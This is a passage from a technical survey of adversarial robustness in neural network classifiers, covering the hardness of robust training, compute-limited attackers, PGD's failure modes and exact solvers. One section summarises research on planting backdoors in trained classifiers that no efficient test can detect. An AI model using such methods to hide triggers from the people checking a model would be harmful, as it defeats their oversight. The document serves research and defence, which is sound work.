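If $w$ is false, the formula requires both $b$ and not $b$, so the attacker cannot make it true and the network is robust. If we replace the second clause with (not $w$ or not $b$), the attacker can always make the formula true by setting $b$ to the opposite of $w$, so no weight makes the network robust.

The theorem as printed contains a small error. The problem is stated as whether weights exist such that, if they are valid, the network is robust. An "if" statement with a false condition counts as true, so any invalid weights, such as those with a weight of $1/2$, would satisfy it. The answer would then be yes for every formula, and the problem would be trivial. The theorem holds with the condition used in the proof, which is that the weights are valid and the network is robust.

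The hardness comes from limiting the trainer to weights of 0 or 1 in a fixed circuit. A trainer who can choose any weights can set the last layer to zero. The network then gives the same answer for every input, so it is perfectly robust. The theorem has no accuracy requirement to exclude this. Requiring the right answer at the clean input would change nothing, since every valid choice of weights already gives 0 there. Real trainers, by contrast, choose real-valued weights and need accuracy on many inputs.

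A trainer who finds robust weights may still have no short proof that they are robust, because some robust networks have no such proof unless NP equals coNP. If every robust network had one, deciding whether robust weights exist would be in NP, since the weights and the proof together would form a short certificate that can be checked efficiently. Particular networks can still have short proofs, and a trainer can aim for such networks, for example by keeping ReLUs stable over the threat set.

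Marro and Lombardi suggest that their theorem helps explain why new defences keep failing. Carlini and Wagner, for example, broke defensive distillation and a series of detectors for adversarial examples, and other researchers broke ensembles of weak defences. Marro and Lombardi argue by analogy with solvers, which in practice have much more trouble with "exists, for all" formulas than with ordinary satisfiability. They conjecture that training a robust model is likewise much harder in practice than attacking one.

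The inference is weak. Attacking is NP-hard as well, so by the same worst-case reasoning the attackers should have failed, yet they succeeded with heuristics. Ordinary training is also NP-hard in the worst case, even for very small networks, and gradient descent routinely trains large ones. Marro and Lombardi themselves list simpler advantages for the attacker, which would remain if P equalled NP. The attacker can study the finished model, while the defender has to guess what the attacks will look like. The attacker can also concentrate on one input at a time, while the defender has to protect a large part of the input space without losing much accuracy.

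### Attackers have limits too

If finding the worst perturbation is hard, it is hard for attackers too. A defender might therefore settle for robustness against attackers with realistic resources, as cryptographers do. Almost all encryption in use would fail against someone with unlimited computing time, and its designers only promise security against attackers limited to polynomial-time computation.

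Mądry and colleagues introduce the first-order adversary, an attacker who uses gradients of the loss with respect to the input. They conjecture that no such attacker will find much higher losses than projected gradient descent (PGD) does, in which case a network trained to withstand PGD would withstand all of them. They limit the attacker's method instead of the attacker's computing time, arguing that the complexity of many machine-learning problems is poorly understood and that first-order methods solve the vast majority of optimization problems in the field.

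But a real attacker can use methods other than gradients, such as the semidefinite program that solves the square, or the exact solvers. Cryptographers usually also have a proof that breaking their scheme would solve some well-studied problem, such as factoring large numbers. Experiments support the conjecture about first-order attackers, but it has no such proof.

The training attack also gets much less computation per image than a real attacker can use, because it has to run so often. The MNIST training set has 60,000 images, so 100 passes through it take 6 million attacks. An attacker with 1% of that computation and a single target image can use 60,000 times as much on it as training used on each attack. That can be enough to run a different kind of algorithm, such as an exact solver. The solver of Tjeng and colleagues averaged 136 seconds per image on a PGD-trained network. An attacker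 can easily wait that long for one image, but 6 million such attacks in a row would take 26 years.

Polynomial time is too coarse a notion to describe this difference, since both sides stay within it. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, compare attackers and defenders with specific budgets. Their attacker isn't confined to a small ball around an input. Instead, the attacker sends a batch of inputs that the defender should get mostly wrong but can't tell apart from natural ones. They prove that for every classification task that is learnable with a small enough budget, at least one of two things exists:

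- an attack with a budget of order $S$ that fools every defender with a budget well below $\sqrt{S}$, or
- a defence with a budget of order $S$ that withstands every attacker with a budget well below $\sqrt{S}$.

When $S = 10^{12}$ operations, the opponents have fewer than about a million. The theorem shows that a large enough computational advantage can produce a single attack that works against all weaker defenders, unless a defence exists that stops all weaker attackers. It doesn't determine which of the two exists for a given task.

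Defenders can also use computation after the attack arrives. Marro and Lombardi propose a system called Counter-Attack, which runs an exact attack of radius $\varepsilon$ on every incoming input and declines to answer if the attack succeeds. If an attacker changes the network's answer by moving $x$ to any $x'$ at most $\varepsilon$ away, then $x$ is an adversarial example for $x'$, so the exact attack on $x'$ succeeds and the system declines to answer.

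An attacker with a larger radius has to find a misclassified input that is itself robust at radius $\varepsilon$. Marro and Lombardi prove that this "exists, for all" problem is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete. The attacker's problem is therefore harder than the defender's in the worst case, although they expect the attack to be easy in practice when the attacker's radius is much larger than $\varepsilon$. The defender has to solve an NP-hard problem for each input and decline every clean input that has an adversarial example nearby. If the system uses PGD for the check instead, it never declines a robust input, but it lets through any attack for which PGD fails to find a perturbation that changes the classification back.

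For tasks that can have many valid answers, such as generating text, Gluch and colleagues prove that computation after training can help a defender resist attacks. Under several cryptographic assumptions, they construct a task for which a defender with a training budget of order $S$, plus roughly $\sqrt{S}$ more per attack, withstands attackers with budgets of order $S$. No fixed model with the same training budget withstands even attackers with far smaller budgets.

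### Adversarial examples that fast attackers can't find

Limiting an attacker's computing time protects a classifier only if adversarial examples exist but take a long time to find. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, identify a broad setting in which the limit gives no protection. They assume that an input's coordinates are independent, and they measure a perturbation by its Hamming distance, the number of coordinates it changes. If the classifier errs on a constant fraction $\mu$ of inputs, a polynomial-time attacker can turn almost any input into one the classifier gets wrong by changing on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ of the $n$ coordinates.

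The attacker goes through the coordinates in order. At each one, the attacker samples random completions of the remaining coordinates to estimate the chance that the finished input will be an error. Three cases follow:

- If some value for the coordinate would raise this chance by about $1/\sqrt{n}$ or more, the attacker chooses that value.
- Otherwise, if the coordinate's original value would lower the chance, the attacker replaces it with one that doesn't.
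- In all other cases the coordinate stays as it is.

To reach an error rate of $\rho$, the attacker changes on average at most

$$\frac{2}{\mu}\sqrt{n \ln\frac{2}{1-\rho}}$$

coordinates. With an initial error rate of 10% and a target of 99%, this is about 46,000 out of a million coordinates, or 4.6%. For an MNIST image with 784 pixels the formula gives 1,289, more than the image has, so at that size the bound is empty.

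The theorem's assumptions also don't fit attacks on images. Neighbouring pixels are far from independent, and Hamming distance lets each changed pixel take any value, while an $\ell_\infty$ attacker can change every pixel but only slightly. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that limited computation hinders attacks on image classifiers.

Garg and colleagues built a task in which it is a serious obstacle. They use digital signatures, which come with two keys. Whoever has the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature, but no fast algorithm can forge one. (This assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute and hard to invert.)

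One construction starts from any task with a classifier that has adversarial examples, and attaches a short signature and the matching public key to each input. The new classifier rejects the input if the signature fails a check, and otherwise answers as before. An attacker who perturbs the input also needs a new signature, which takes too long to forge. The attacker can't swap in a public key whose private key they know either, because an error-correcting code spreads the key over so many bits that a small perturbation can't turn it into another key. An attacker with unlimited time can still find a valid signature by trying them all. Since signatures are short, replacing one makes the perturbation only slightly larger than the one this attacker needed before.

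This version relies on the classifier being able to reject an input, but in a second version the classifier always answers. Each input carries $n$ copies of a signature, which is valid if the label is 1 and invalid if the label is 0. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is valid. A fast attacker can't change the answer from 0 to 1, because that requires forging a signature, or from 1 to 0, because that requires damaging all $n$ copies. An attacker with unlimited computing power can forge one signature and write it over a single copy. This works on every input with label 0, so the error rate under attack is 1/2, compared with almost zero for fast attackers.

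The signature task doesn't contradict the result of Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, which assumes independent coordinates, because a valid signature depends on the message and the key. The task shows that a large gap between fast and unlimited attackers is possible. But the gap comes from signatures added before the attacker sees the input, and ordinary photographs don't have them. Garg and colleagues leave open whether natural tasks such as image classification can have a similar gap.

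### Secret keys

Some attackers can find adversarial perturbations quickly because they have secret information. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a company that trains a classifier for a client and secretly keeps a key. With the key, the company can change any input slightly so that the classifier gives a different answer. No polynomial-time test can distinguish this classifier from an honestly trained one without the key. Some of the paper's constructions guarantee this only against tests that query the classifier, while others also cover tests that see all its weights.

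Suppose that the honest training method always produced perfectly robust classifiers. A fast attacker who found an adversarial example in the tampered classifier could then tell it apart from an honest one, which contradicts undetectability. Every input to the tampered classifier would then have an adversarial example that the company could find immediately with its key, but that no fast attacker could find without it. Because the company also runs in polynomial time, an attack that no outsider can beat may still be far from the best that a fast attacker can do. Testing the classifier with PGD would not expose that gap, even if every PGD attack failed.

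The guarantee for tests that inspect the weights covers only networks with one hidden layer of random weights, where training adjusts just the layer after it. For networks with cosine units, the proof assumes that certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case, and for ReLU networks it assumes that a problem about finding hidden cliques in random graphs is hard on average. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether these backdoors can survive further training by gradient descent. They also describe a partial remedy that doesn't require detecting the backdoor. It averages the classifier's answers over random noise added to the input, which blocks perturbations much smaller than the noise, but more noise makes the classifier less accurate.

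An undetectable backdoor doesn't guarantee the company an advantage over outsiders if the honest classifier already has adversarial examples. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the construction with cosine units, a fast attacker without the key can do better than the key allows. Their own construction fixes this, but for a different kind of adversarial example, a pair of clearly different inputs for which the network gives almost the same output.

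The construction works for deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses $n$ integer inputs to $m$ numbers. The later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much. This excludes the ordinary ReLU, which maps all negative numbers to zero, but allows variants that don't. The secret key is a vector that the first layer maps almost to zero, so adding it to any input barely changes the output. Under standard lattice assumptions, no fast algorithm can find a pair of inputs whose outputs are anywhere near as close without the key.

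Such pairs also exist in honestly trained networks of this kind, where nobody has a key. If $n$ is 100 times $m$, a random matrix typically shrinks some vectors with entries $\pm 1$ to around $2^{-100}$, or $10^{-30}$, of the usual size. The best known polynomial-time algorithm only finds vectors that shrink to roughly a tenth of the usual size, ignoring constant factors. Unlike the signature task, this example relies on a random layer that people use for ordinary reasons, to reduce the number of inputs while roughly preserving distances. But adversarial training looks for small changes to the input that cause large changes in the output, and the theorem doesn't cover those.

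### When learning is the hard part

Other work limits the learner's computation instead of the attacker's. *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why known classifiers aren't robust: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. The paper proves that, for a broad range of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, a learner with unlimited time can find one from relatively few examples, which is evidence against the second reason.

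They also construct a task in which computation is the obstacle to learning a robust classifier. A simple linear classifier solves the task but is not robust. A robust classifier exists, but any algorithm that learns only from averages over the data needs exponentially many averages to learn one, even if each average is exponentially precise. Such algorithms include the usual forms of gradient descent.

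*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee et al., 2018) extends the hardness of robust learning to every polynomial-time learner, under a standard cryptographic assumption related to factoring. The task is to distinguish random bit strings from the output of a generator that uses two secret primes. Someone who knows the primes can compute a classifier that tolerates perturbations about as large as the inputs, but a polynomial-time learner that sees only examples can't do noticeably better than guessing. Adding a coordinate that contains the label makes ordinary classification trivial. Robust classification stays as hard as before, because an attacker can overwrite that coordinate with a small perturbation.

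The difficulty here lies in learning, not in the attack. The worst perturbation against a classifier that reads the extra coordinate is obvious. Even if adversarial training had a fast, exact attack for every network it encountered, the whole procedure would be a polynomial-time learner if it took polynomially many steps, so it would still fail on this task.

Both kinds of hardness can occur together. Garg and colleagues add their signatures to a task on which no polynomial-time learner becomes robust. In the combined task, an attacker with unlimited time can fool any classifier that a fast learner produces, but at least one classifier withstands every fast attacker.

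## How does projected gradient ascent fail on a nonconcave loss?

Projected gradient ascent (PGD) uses only the slope of the loss at its current point. On a concave loss, that is enough to find the worst perturbation. But a ReLU network's loss is not a concave function of the input, so PGD can stop far below the maximum, at a point where the slope doesn't indicate that the loss is higher elsewhere.

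### Why the loss isn't concave

A function $f$ is concave if its graph never dips below the straight line between two of its points:

$$f\big((1-t)u + tv\big) \;\ge\; (1-t)\,f(u) + t\,f(v) \qquad \text{for } 0 \le t \le 1.$$

If $f$ is concave and $f(v) > f(u)$, then $f$ is greater than $f(u)$ everywhere on the segment from $u$ to $v$ except at $u$, including points arbitrarily close to $u$. So $u$ can't be a local maximum, which means every local maximum of a concave function is global.

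A ReLU is convex rather than concave, because its slope jumps from 0 to 1 where it switches on. It therefore bends the margin upward if its output weight is positive and downward if the weight is negative. Trained networks have weights of both signs, so their margins are usually neither convex nor concave.

Between bends the margin is affine, so unless it is constant there, it rises in some direction until it reaches the edge of the linear region or of the threat set. When the threat set is an $\ell_\infty$ ball, which is a box, the largest margin is therefore always reached somewhere that enough of these boundaries meet to determine a single point. Soltanalian used this to find the exact maximum of small networks with three inputs and 32 ReLUs. Three planes determine a point, and there are 32 planes where a ReLU switches plus the six faces of the box, so checking 8,436 triples was enough.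 If every bend turns upward, as in the cut network, only the corners of the box need to be checked.

Cross-entropy adds upward curvature of its own, which can trap PGD even without any ReLUs. Take a single input, perturbations $\delta$ between $-1$ and $1$, and two wrong classes with margins $3\delta - 2$ and $-3\delta - 4$. The loss is

$$L(\delta) = \log\big(1 + e^{3\delta - 2} + e^{-3\delta - 4}\big).$$

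At $\delta = 1$ the loss is 1.31 and the classifier is wrong. The loss is lowest at $\delta = -1/3$, and PGD moves away from that point on either side. If it starts to the left, it ends at $\delta = -1$, where the loss is 0.32 and the classifier is right. This happens for one random start in three. Attacking each wrong class separately avoids the problem, because each margin is affine.

### What a gradient method guarantees

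The standard guarantee for gradient methods concerns smooth losses, whose gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved. Suppose for now that there is no threat set, and that each step moves along the gradient itself, instead of its sign, with step size $1/\beta$. Such a step raises the loss by at least $\|\nabla L\|^2 / (2\beta)$. If the loss can rise by at most $\Delta$ in total, the gradient can't stay large for long. After $T$ steps,

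$$\min_{t < T} \|\nabla L(\delta^t)\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\beta\Delta}{T}.$$

With $\beta = \Delta = 1$, projected gradient ascent takes at most 20,000 steps to find an approximate stationary point where the gradient has norm 0.01. The guarantee does not compare the loss at this point with the global maximum. *Recent Theoretical Advances in Non-Convex Optimization* (2020) warns that the point could be a saddle point or even the wrong kind of extremum. *Convex Until Proven Guilty* (2017) notes that approximating the global optimum can take time exponential in the dimension.

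The cut network's output is at its minimum at the clean input, but PGD started there never moves. Every ReLU is exactly at its switching point, where standard software sets the slope to zero, so the computed gradient is zero. A random start avoids this problem.

An ascent method confined to a threat set can stop at a point where the gradient is nonzero. In a box, it can stop when every coordinate either has zero slope or is already at the end of its range that the slope points towards. Such a point is called a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point, and computing one exactly can be hard. *The Complexity of Computing KKT Solutions of Quadratic Programs* (Fearnley, Goldberg and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for quadratic functions on the box $[0,1]^n$, this problem is complete for CLS, a class of problems that probably has no general polynomial-time algorithm. Approximate KKT points are easier to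 find, since the time needed grows only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks.

A KKT point need not be a local maximum either. Consider

$$q(x_1, x_2) = 4x_1x_2 - x_1^2 - x_2^2$$

on the box $[0,1]^2$. At the origin the gradient is zero, and moving along either axis lowers $q$. Moving along the diagonal raises it, because $q(t,t) = 2t^2$. In two dimensions this is easy to spot. For $n$ variables, Murty and Kabadi (1987), in *Some NP-complete problems in quadratic and nonlinear programming*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given point fails to be a local optimum. Their functions satisfy $q(tx) = t^2 q(x)$, so if $q$ is positive anywhere in the box, it is also positive arbitrarily close to the origin. Checking the origin's immediate surroundings is therefore as hard as searching the whole box. Murty and Kabadi complained that textbooks and software manuals left readers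 with the impression that algorithms for nonconvex problems converge to a local optimum.

Ahmadi and Zhang (2020), in *On the Complexity of Finding a Local Minimizer of a Quadratic Function*, showed that unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm always finds a local optimum of a quadratic function on a general polytope. This does not follow from the hardness of checking whether a given point is a local optimum, since another local optimum might be easy to find.

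The scaling argument also applies to ReLU networks. In the weighted cut network, the origin is not a local maximum exactly when the output is positive at some point. Deciding whether such a point exists is NP-complete, so checking whether the clean input is a local maximum can be as hard as carrying out the whole attack. *Testing Stationarity Concepts for ReLU Networks* (Tian and So, 2023) shows that even an approximate version of the first-order test is coNP-hard for general piecewise linear functions.

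Having few inputs helps only up to a point. *Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses* (Ye, 2026) gives a test for local optimality of piecewise affine functions of $d$ variables. The test runs in polynomial time for each fixed $d$, but the exponent grows with $d$. Ye also shows that an exponent growing more slowly than $d$ would give unexpectedly fast algorithms for finding cliques.

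These hard cases all require many ReLU boundaries to meet at the point being checked. Away from these boundaries, the network is locally affine, and one gradient is enough to check for a local maximum. PGD from a random start rarely lands exactly on a boundary, so it can usually confirm that it has reached a local maximum, but it has no comparable test for whether that maximum is global.

### Stuck on the square

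On the cut network for the square, PGD can get stuck at 2, half the maximum. The output is

$$g(x) = |x_1 - x_2| + |x_2 - x_3| + |x_3 - x_4| + |x_4 - x_1|,$$

and it reaches its maximum of 4 at $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,0,1)$. Start PGD at $(0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1)$, where the output is 1.6. The first coordinate is larger than both of its neighbours, $x_2$ and $x_4$, so raising it increases two distances and its slope is $+2$. The fourth is smaller than both of its neighbours and has slope $-2$. The second lies between its neighbours, so moving it lengthens one distance by as much as it shortens the other, and its slope is 0. The same is true of the third.

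With a step size of 0.1, one step leads to $(1, 0.8, 0.2, 0)$, where the output is

$$0.2 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 1 = 2.$$

Further steps push $x_1$ and $x_4$ against the sides of the box and leave $x_2$ and $x_3$ where they are. The resulting point is a local maximum, and smaller steps don't help. Momentum, which adds part of the previous step to the next one, doesn't help either, because $x_2$ and $x_3$ never moved.

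Yet an attacker could get from here to the maximum without the output ever decreasing. Lowering $x_2$ from 0.8 to 0.2 leaves the output at 2, lowering it further to 0 raises the output to 2.4, and raising $x_3$ to 1 then brings it to 4. PGD does not find this path because the first part is flat.

For a uniformly random start, only the order of the four coordinates matters. If the two largest are at opposite vertices of the square, each is larger than both its neighbours, and each of the other two is smaller than both its neighbours. The two largest then rise to the top of their ranges, the other two fall to the bottom, and the output reaches 4. If the two largest are at adjacent vertices, two coordinates lie between their neighbours and do not move, and the output stops at 2. Two of the six pairs of vertices are opposite, so PGD finds the maximum with probability $1/3$. Ten random starts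 all miss it with probability $(2/3)^{10}$, or about 1.7%, so restarts work well on a single square.

### The restart experiments

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues used restarts to explore the loss of trained networks. For each of five example images, they ran PGD from $10^5$ random points in the $\ell_\infty$ ball until the loss levelled off. They tested both ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On the adversarially trained networks, the final losses were low and tightly clustered, with no outliers.

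The runs found more than one maximum. The distances between the final points were close to those between random points in the ball, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. On the line between two maxima, the loss was convex and dipped in the middle, but it stayed well above the loss at a random point. The near-right angles mainly show that the maxima are unrelated, because two perturbations with random signs in 784 dimensions typically form an angle within about two degrees of 90.

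This concentration is the main evidence for their conjecture that no first-order attack does much better than PGD. They expected any isolated, much higher maxima to be hard for such attacks to find. The 2017 text calls PGD an "optimal" first-order adversary, but "optimal" is replaced with "reliable" in a later version.

Their own accuracy figures already show that a single run isn't enough. On the adversarially trained MNIST network, 20 restarts lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4% with 40 steps per run, and from 91.8% to 89.3% with 100 steps. The public leaderboard for a network of theirs, *mnist challenge*, gives a similar picture:

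| Attack, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| FGSM, cross-entropy | 96.36% |
| 100-step PGD, margin-based loss | 93.04% |
| 100-step PGD, cross-entropy | 92.52% |
| Same with margin-based loss, 50 restarts | 89.71% |
| Same with cross-entropy, 50 restarts | 89.62% |
| First-order attack that also chooses a target class | 88.85% |

Fifty restarts found adversarial examples for another 2.9% of the images, and attacks aimed at a chosen target class found some that the restarts had missed. The losses can still be tightly clustered, because a small rise in loss is enough to change the predicted class when the margin is close to zero.

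### A hundred squares

Concentrated losses aren't necessarily near the maximum. In an invented example, a cut network adds up the outputs of 100 separate squares. It has 400 inputs and 800 ReLUs, and its maximum is 400.

No edge connects different squares, so PGD treats each one independently. From a uniformly random start, each square ends at 4 with probability $1/3$ and at 2 otherwise. If $B$ squares end at 4, the total is $200 + 2B$, with mean and standard deviation

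$$200 + 2 \cdot \frac{100}{3} \approx 267, \qquad 2\sqrt{100 \cdot \frac13 \cdot \frac23} \approx 9.4.$$

The best of $10^5$ restarts typically reaches a loss of about 308. The true maximum is 30% higher, and a single run reaches it with probability $3^{-100}$, about $2 \times 10^{-48}$.

This network reproduces the pattern that Mądry and colleagues observed. The final values are tightly clustered, and the angle between two final perturbations, measured from the centre of the box, is typically within about four degrees of 90. The output is convex on the line between any two of them. Going from 10,000 restarts to 100,000 raises the best value by less than 2%, so the attack seems to have nearly reached the maximum. With a threshold of 350, all the restarts would almost certainly fail, and the classifier would wrongly appear robust.

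Restarting projected gradient ascent from new points improves the best loss found only slowly, because the loss each run reaches is a sum of many nearly independent outcomes. Such sums cluster around their average, while the maximum requires every outcome to be favourable at once. Most restarts therefore end near the average, and it takes many to reach the upper tail.

This instance is easy to solve by setting alternate vertices of each square to 0 and 1. PGD also solves it if the attacker keeps the best result for each square separately. After 30 restarts, the chance that any square is still below 4 is then under 0.1%. So the example shows a limit of restarts, not computational hardness. Trained networks don't split into independent parts like this, so the example doesn't predict how much PGD misses on them.

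### Later evidence on restarts

Researchers still infer that an attack is close to its limit when more computation barely improves it. *MemLoss* (2025), which proposes a training method, reports that more steps and more restarts lowered a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy only slightly, and takes this as a sign that the attack was reaching its potential. More steps and restarts would also make little difference in the hundred squares example, even though the attack there is not close to the maximum loss.

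*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) provides a counterexample among trained networks. On seven CIFAR models, adding restarts changed the accuracy under PGD by at most about 0.3 percentage points, yet an ensemble of different attacks lowered accuracy by up to 3 points more than PGD on CIFAR-10 and up to 7 points more on CIFAR-100. The PGD attack restarted only when a run began to repeat itself, so two of the four CIFAR-100 models had few restarts. On ImageNet, PGD came within one point of the ensemble for all but one model.

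Restarts matter less for comparing models than for measuring one model's robustness. In *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025), three random starts raised the attack's success rate on every dataset but didn't change which type of model was more vulnerable. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026), rankings of 20 image encoders based on one restart and on five had a rank correlation above 0.97. A stable ranking doesn't show that either attack came close to the maximum, since both could fall short by a similar amount on every model.

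The loss curve of a single run also doesn't reliably show which model is more robust, according to *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026). The study recorded 20 steps of PGD on two adversarially trained models and found nearly identical curves that both levelled off, with average final losses only 0.052 apart.

### Step rules

PGD can also fail to converge to a local maximum. For example, the concave function $-|\delta|$ has its maximum at 0, but if PGD starts at $\delta = 0.4\alpha$ and takes sign steps of size $\alpha$, it moves to $-0.6\alpha$, then back to $0.4\alpha$, and repeats this cycle forever. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) points out that the sign rule can fail in this way even on problems that ordinary gradient methods solve.

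Doldo and colleagues found that PGD commonly cycles on trained networks, usually on the boundary of the ball. With a fixed step size, each step depends only on the current point, so a run that returns to an earlier point repeats the same steps. On four of five ImageNet models, the median run that failed to fool the network was cycling within 90 steps, so the remaining 900 or so of the recommended 1,000 steps could not have changed the outcome. Successful attacks took a median of two or three steps.

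An attack can avoid cycles by shrinking its steps. Auto-PGD, as *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it, starts with steps of $2\varepsilon$ and adds momentum. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than about 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Adapting the step size this way doesn't always make the attack stronger. In the comparison by Doldo and colleagues, fixed-step PGD reduced accuracy more than Auto-PGD did on five of the seven CIFAR models, by about 10 points or more on three of them. They ran Auto-PGD without tuning, so differences this large may be due more to its settings than to adaptive steps in general.

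Steps can also be too small. In $T$ steps of size $\alpha$, no coordinate can move further than $T\alpha$, which may not be enough to cross the ball. On tabular cybersecurity data, *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) found that PGD with the conventional step size of 0.01 was weaker than FGSM's single full step. PGD overtook it only at step sizes of 0.05 and above.

Other first-order methods sometimes beat PGD. The Frank–Wolfe method moves part of the way towards the corner of the ball that the gradient points to, so it never has to project:

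$$\delta^{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,\delta^t + \gamma\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L).$$

*Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) found that the plain Frank-Wolfe method lowered accuracy more than PGD did for all three types of model on both datasets. This counts against calling PGD the strongest first-order attack. It refutes Mądry and colleagues' conjecture only if the differences are large, because they allowed that other attacks might find slightly better maxima.

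### The choice of loss

Sometimes the loss hides the slope that PGD needs. The gradient of cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the gradients of the margins,

$$\nabla_\delta L = \sum_{j \ne y} p_j \, \nabla_\delta m_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the probability that the network assigns to the wrong class $j$. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, observe that this gradient vanishes at correctly classified points as the scores are scaled up. With two classes and a margin of $-5$, the wrong class has probability 0.0067. If we multiply all scores by 100, the probability becomes about $e^{-500}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. The computed gradient is then exactly zero, and PGD doesn't move, although the network is just as vulnerable as before. Restarts don't help unless one of them happens to land where the margin is close to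 zero or already positive.

Maximizing the margin avoids this problem, because scaling the scores doesn't change the sign of the margin's gradient. Croce and Hein's attack, FAB, is also unaffected by scaling. At each step it replaces the network with its affine approximation and moves towards the nearest point where that approximation changes class. AutoAttack, a widely used ensemble, combines FAB with two versions of Auto-PGD that use different losses and with Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Doldo and colleagues saw only marginal differences between Auto-PGD's two losses, so the loss may matter little on networks with ordinary scores. Croce and Hein conclude that, apart from exact methods, no attack is best for every network.

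## How far do attacks fall short where the exact answer is known?

Measuring how far an attack falls short of the true optimum requires computing that optimum. Exact solvers can do this for small trained networks, and since 2017 researchers have used them to check how close gradient attacks come.

### How an exact solver settles the question

Tjeng and colleagues' solver, MIPVerify, bounds the margin with a linear relaxation and splits the problem on an unstable ReLU whenever the bound is inconclusive. Exact solvers still usually use this method, called branch and bound, according to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026).

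The earlier example of a loose relaxation shows why this can be quick. The margin was

$$|a - b| - |a - c| - |b - c| - \tfrac12$$

on the box $[0,1]^3$. Its true maximum is $-1/2$, but the relaxation gives $+1/2$, so it can't prove the classifier robust. Now split on whether $a \ge b$. In the half where this holds, $|a-b|$ is just $a - b$, with nothing left to relax. The relaxation can overstate the two subtracted distances but never understate them, so by the triangle inequality the bound falls to $-1/2$. The other half works the same way. Three linear programs therefore settle a network with six unstable ReLUs and 64 on/off patterns.

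Throughout the search, the solver tracks the largest margin it has found at an actual perturbation and the highest upper bound on the margin among the branches still open. If the largest margin becomes positive, the solver has found an adversarial example. If the upper bound falls to zero or below, it has a certificate that none exists. If time runs out first, the image stays undecided. The solver can also find the minimum distortion by minimizing distance directly.

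### Errors in distance

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) took 10 MNIST images and looked for the nearest input that a network would assign to each of the nine wrong classes, for a total of 90 cases. The network had about 20,000 weights and fewer than 100 hidden neurons. They first used the Carlini–Wagner attack, a gradient method that minimizes the distance plus a penalty for not yet reaching the target class. Starting from the attack's result, the exact solver Reluplex then found the true minimum distance to within 0.001, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1. They repeated the experiment on a copy of the network trained with PGD.

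Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, Reluplex finished 38 cases on the ordinary network. In those cases, the attack's distance averaged 0.042 and the true minimum averaged 0.038. On the PGD-trained network, Reluplex finished 81 cases, where the attack's distance averaged 0.211 and the true minimum averaged 0.193. On both networks, the exact search improved on the attack by 11.6% on average.

Many individual errors were much larger than the average, with the nearest adversarial example 30% or 40% closer than the one the attack found. At 40%, the attack's perturbation is 1.67 times as large as necessary. Carlini and colleagues traced these errors to local minima. The gradient at first led away from the nearest adversarial example, but gradient descent found it after a small step in the right direction. Random steps made little difference.

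When the attack did badly for one target class, it often did badly for other targets on the same image. For the digit 9 on the PGD-trained network, the exact results were between 21% and 47% better than the attack's. Trying every target class therefore doesn't reliably cancel out the errors.

Exact distances can also test a defence. In the 35 cases that Reluplex finished on both networks, PGD training raised the average minimum distortion from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, although it fell in 7 cases, by 12.8% on average. No future attack can overturn these results for those 35 cases. The attack's average error was about the same on the two networks, so PGD training had not simply made adversarial examples harder for this attack to find.

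Marro and Lombardi ran a much larger comparison in 2023, with 2,241 MNIST images and 2,269 CIFAR-10 images. On each dataset, they trained three small architectures in three ways each: ordinary training, PGD training, and PGD training with the stability penalty of Xiao and colleagues. They attacked every image with seven methods, including PGD, the Carlini–Wagner attack, FGSM and random noise, and kept the nearest adversarial example they found. They computed the true minimum distance with MIPVerify.

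The attack pool's average distance was 4.1% above the true distance on MNIST and 2.2% above it on CIFAR-10. With settings that needed less computation, the same attacks gave 4.7% and 2.0% and took about eight hours on a single desktop computer. The main experiment, including the exact solver, took about 45,000 core-hours. The pool came within one brightness level, or $1/255$, of the true distance on 80% of MNIST images and 98% of CIFAR-10 images. However, $1/255$ is a loose tolerance for CIFAR-10, because it is half the radius used to train those networks.

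The relationship between the attacks' distances and the true distances was almost perfectly linear, with an average $R^2$ of 0.992 on MNIST and 0.997 on CIFAR-10. The attacks' errors were therefore predictable enough to correct, though not necessarily small, since an attack that always overestimated the distance by 50% would have an $R^2$ of exactly 1. Marro and Lombardi fitted corrections on some of the images and tested them on the rest. With the strong attack settings, a correction designed to overstate the true distance on only 1% of images did so on 0.9% to 1.2% of the test images in all 18 configurations. But fitting such a correction requires exact distances, which nobody has for larger networks.

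The pool also did much better than its individual attacks. The table shows how much each attack's average distance exceeded the true average under the strong settings.

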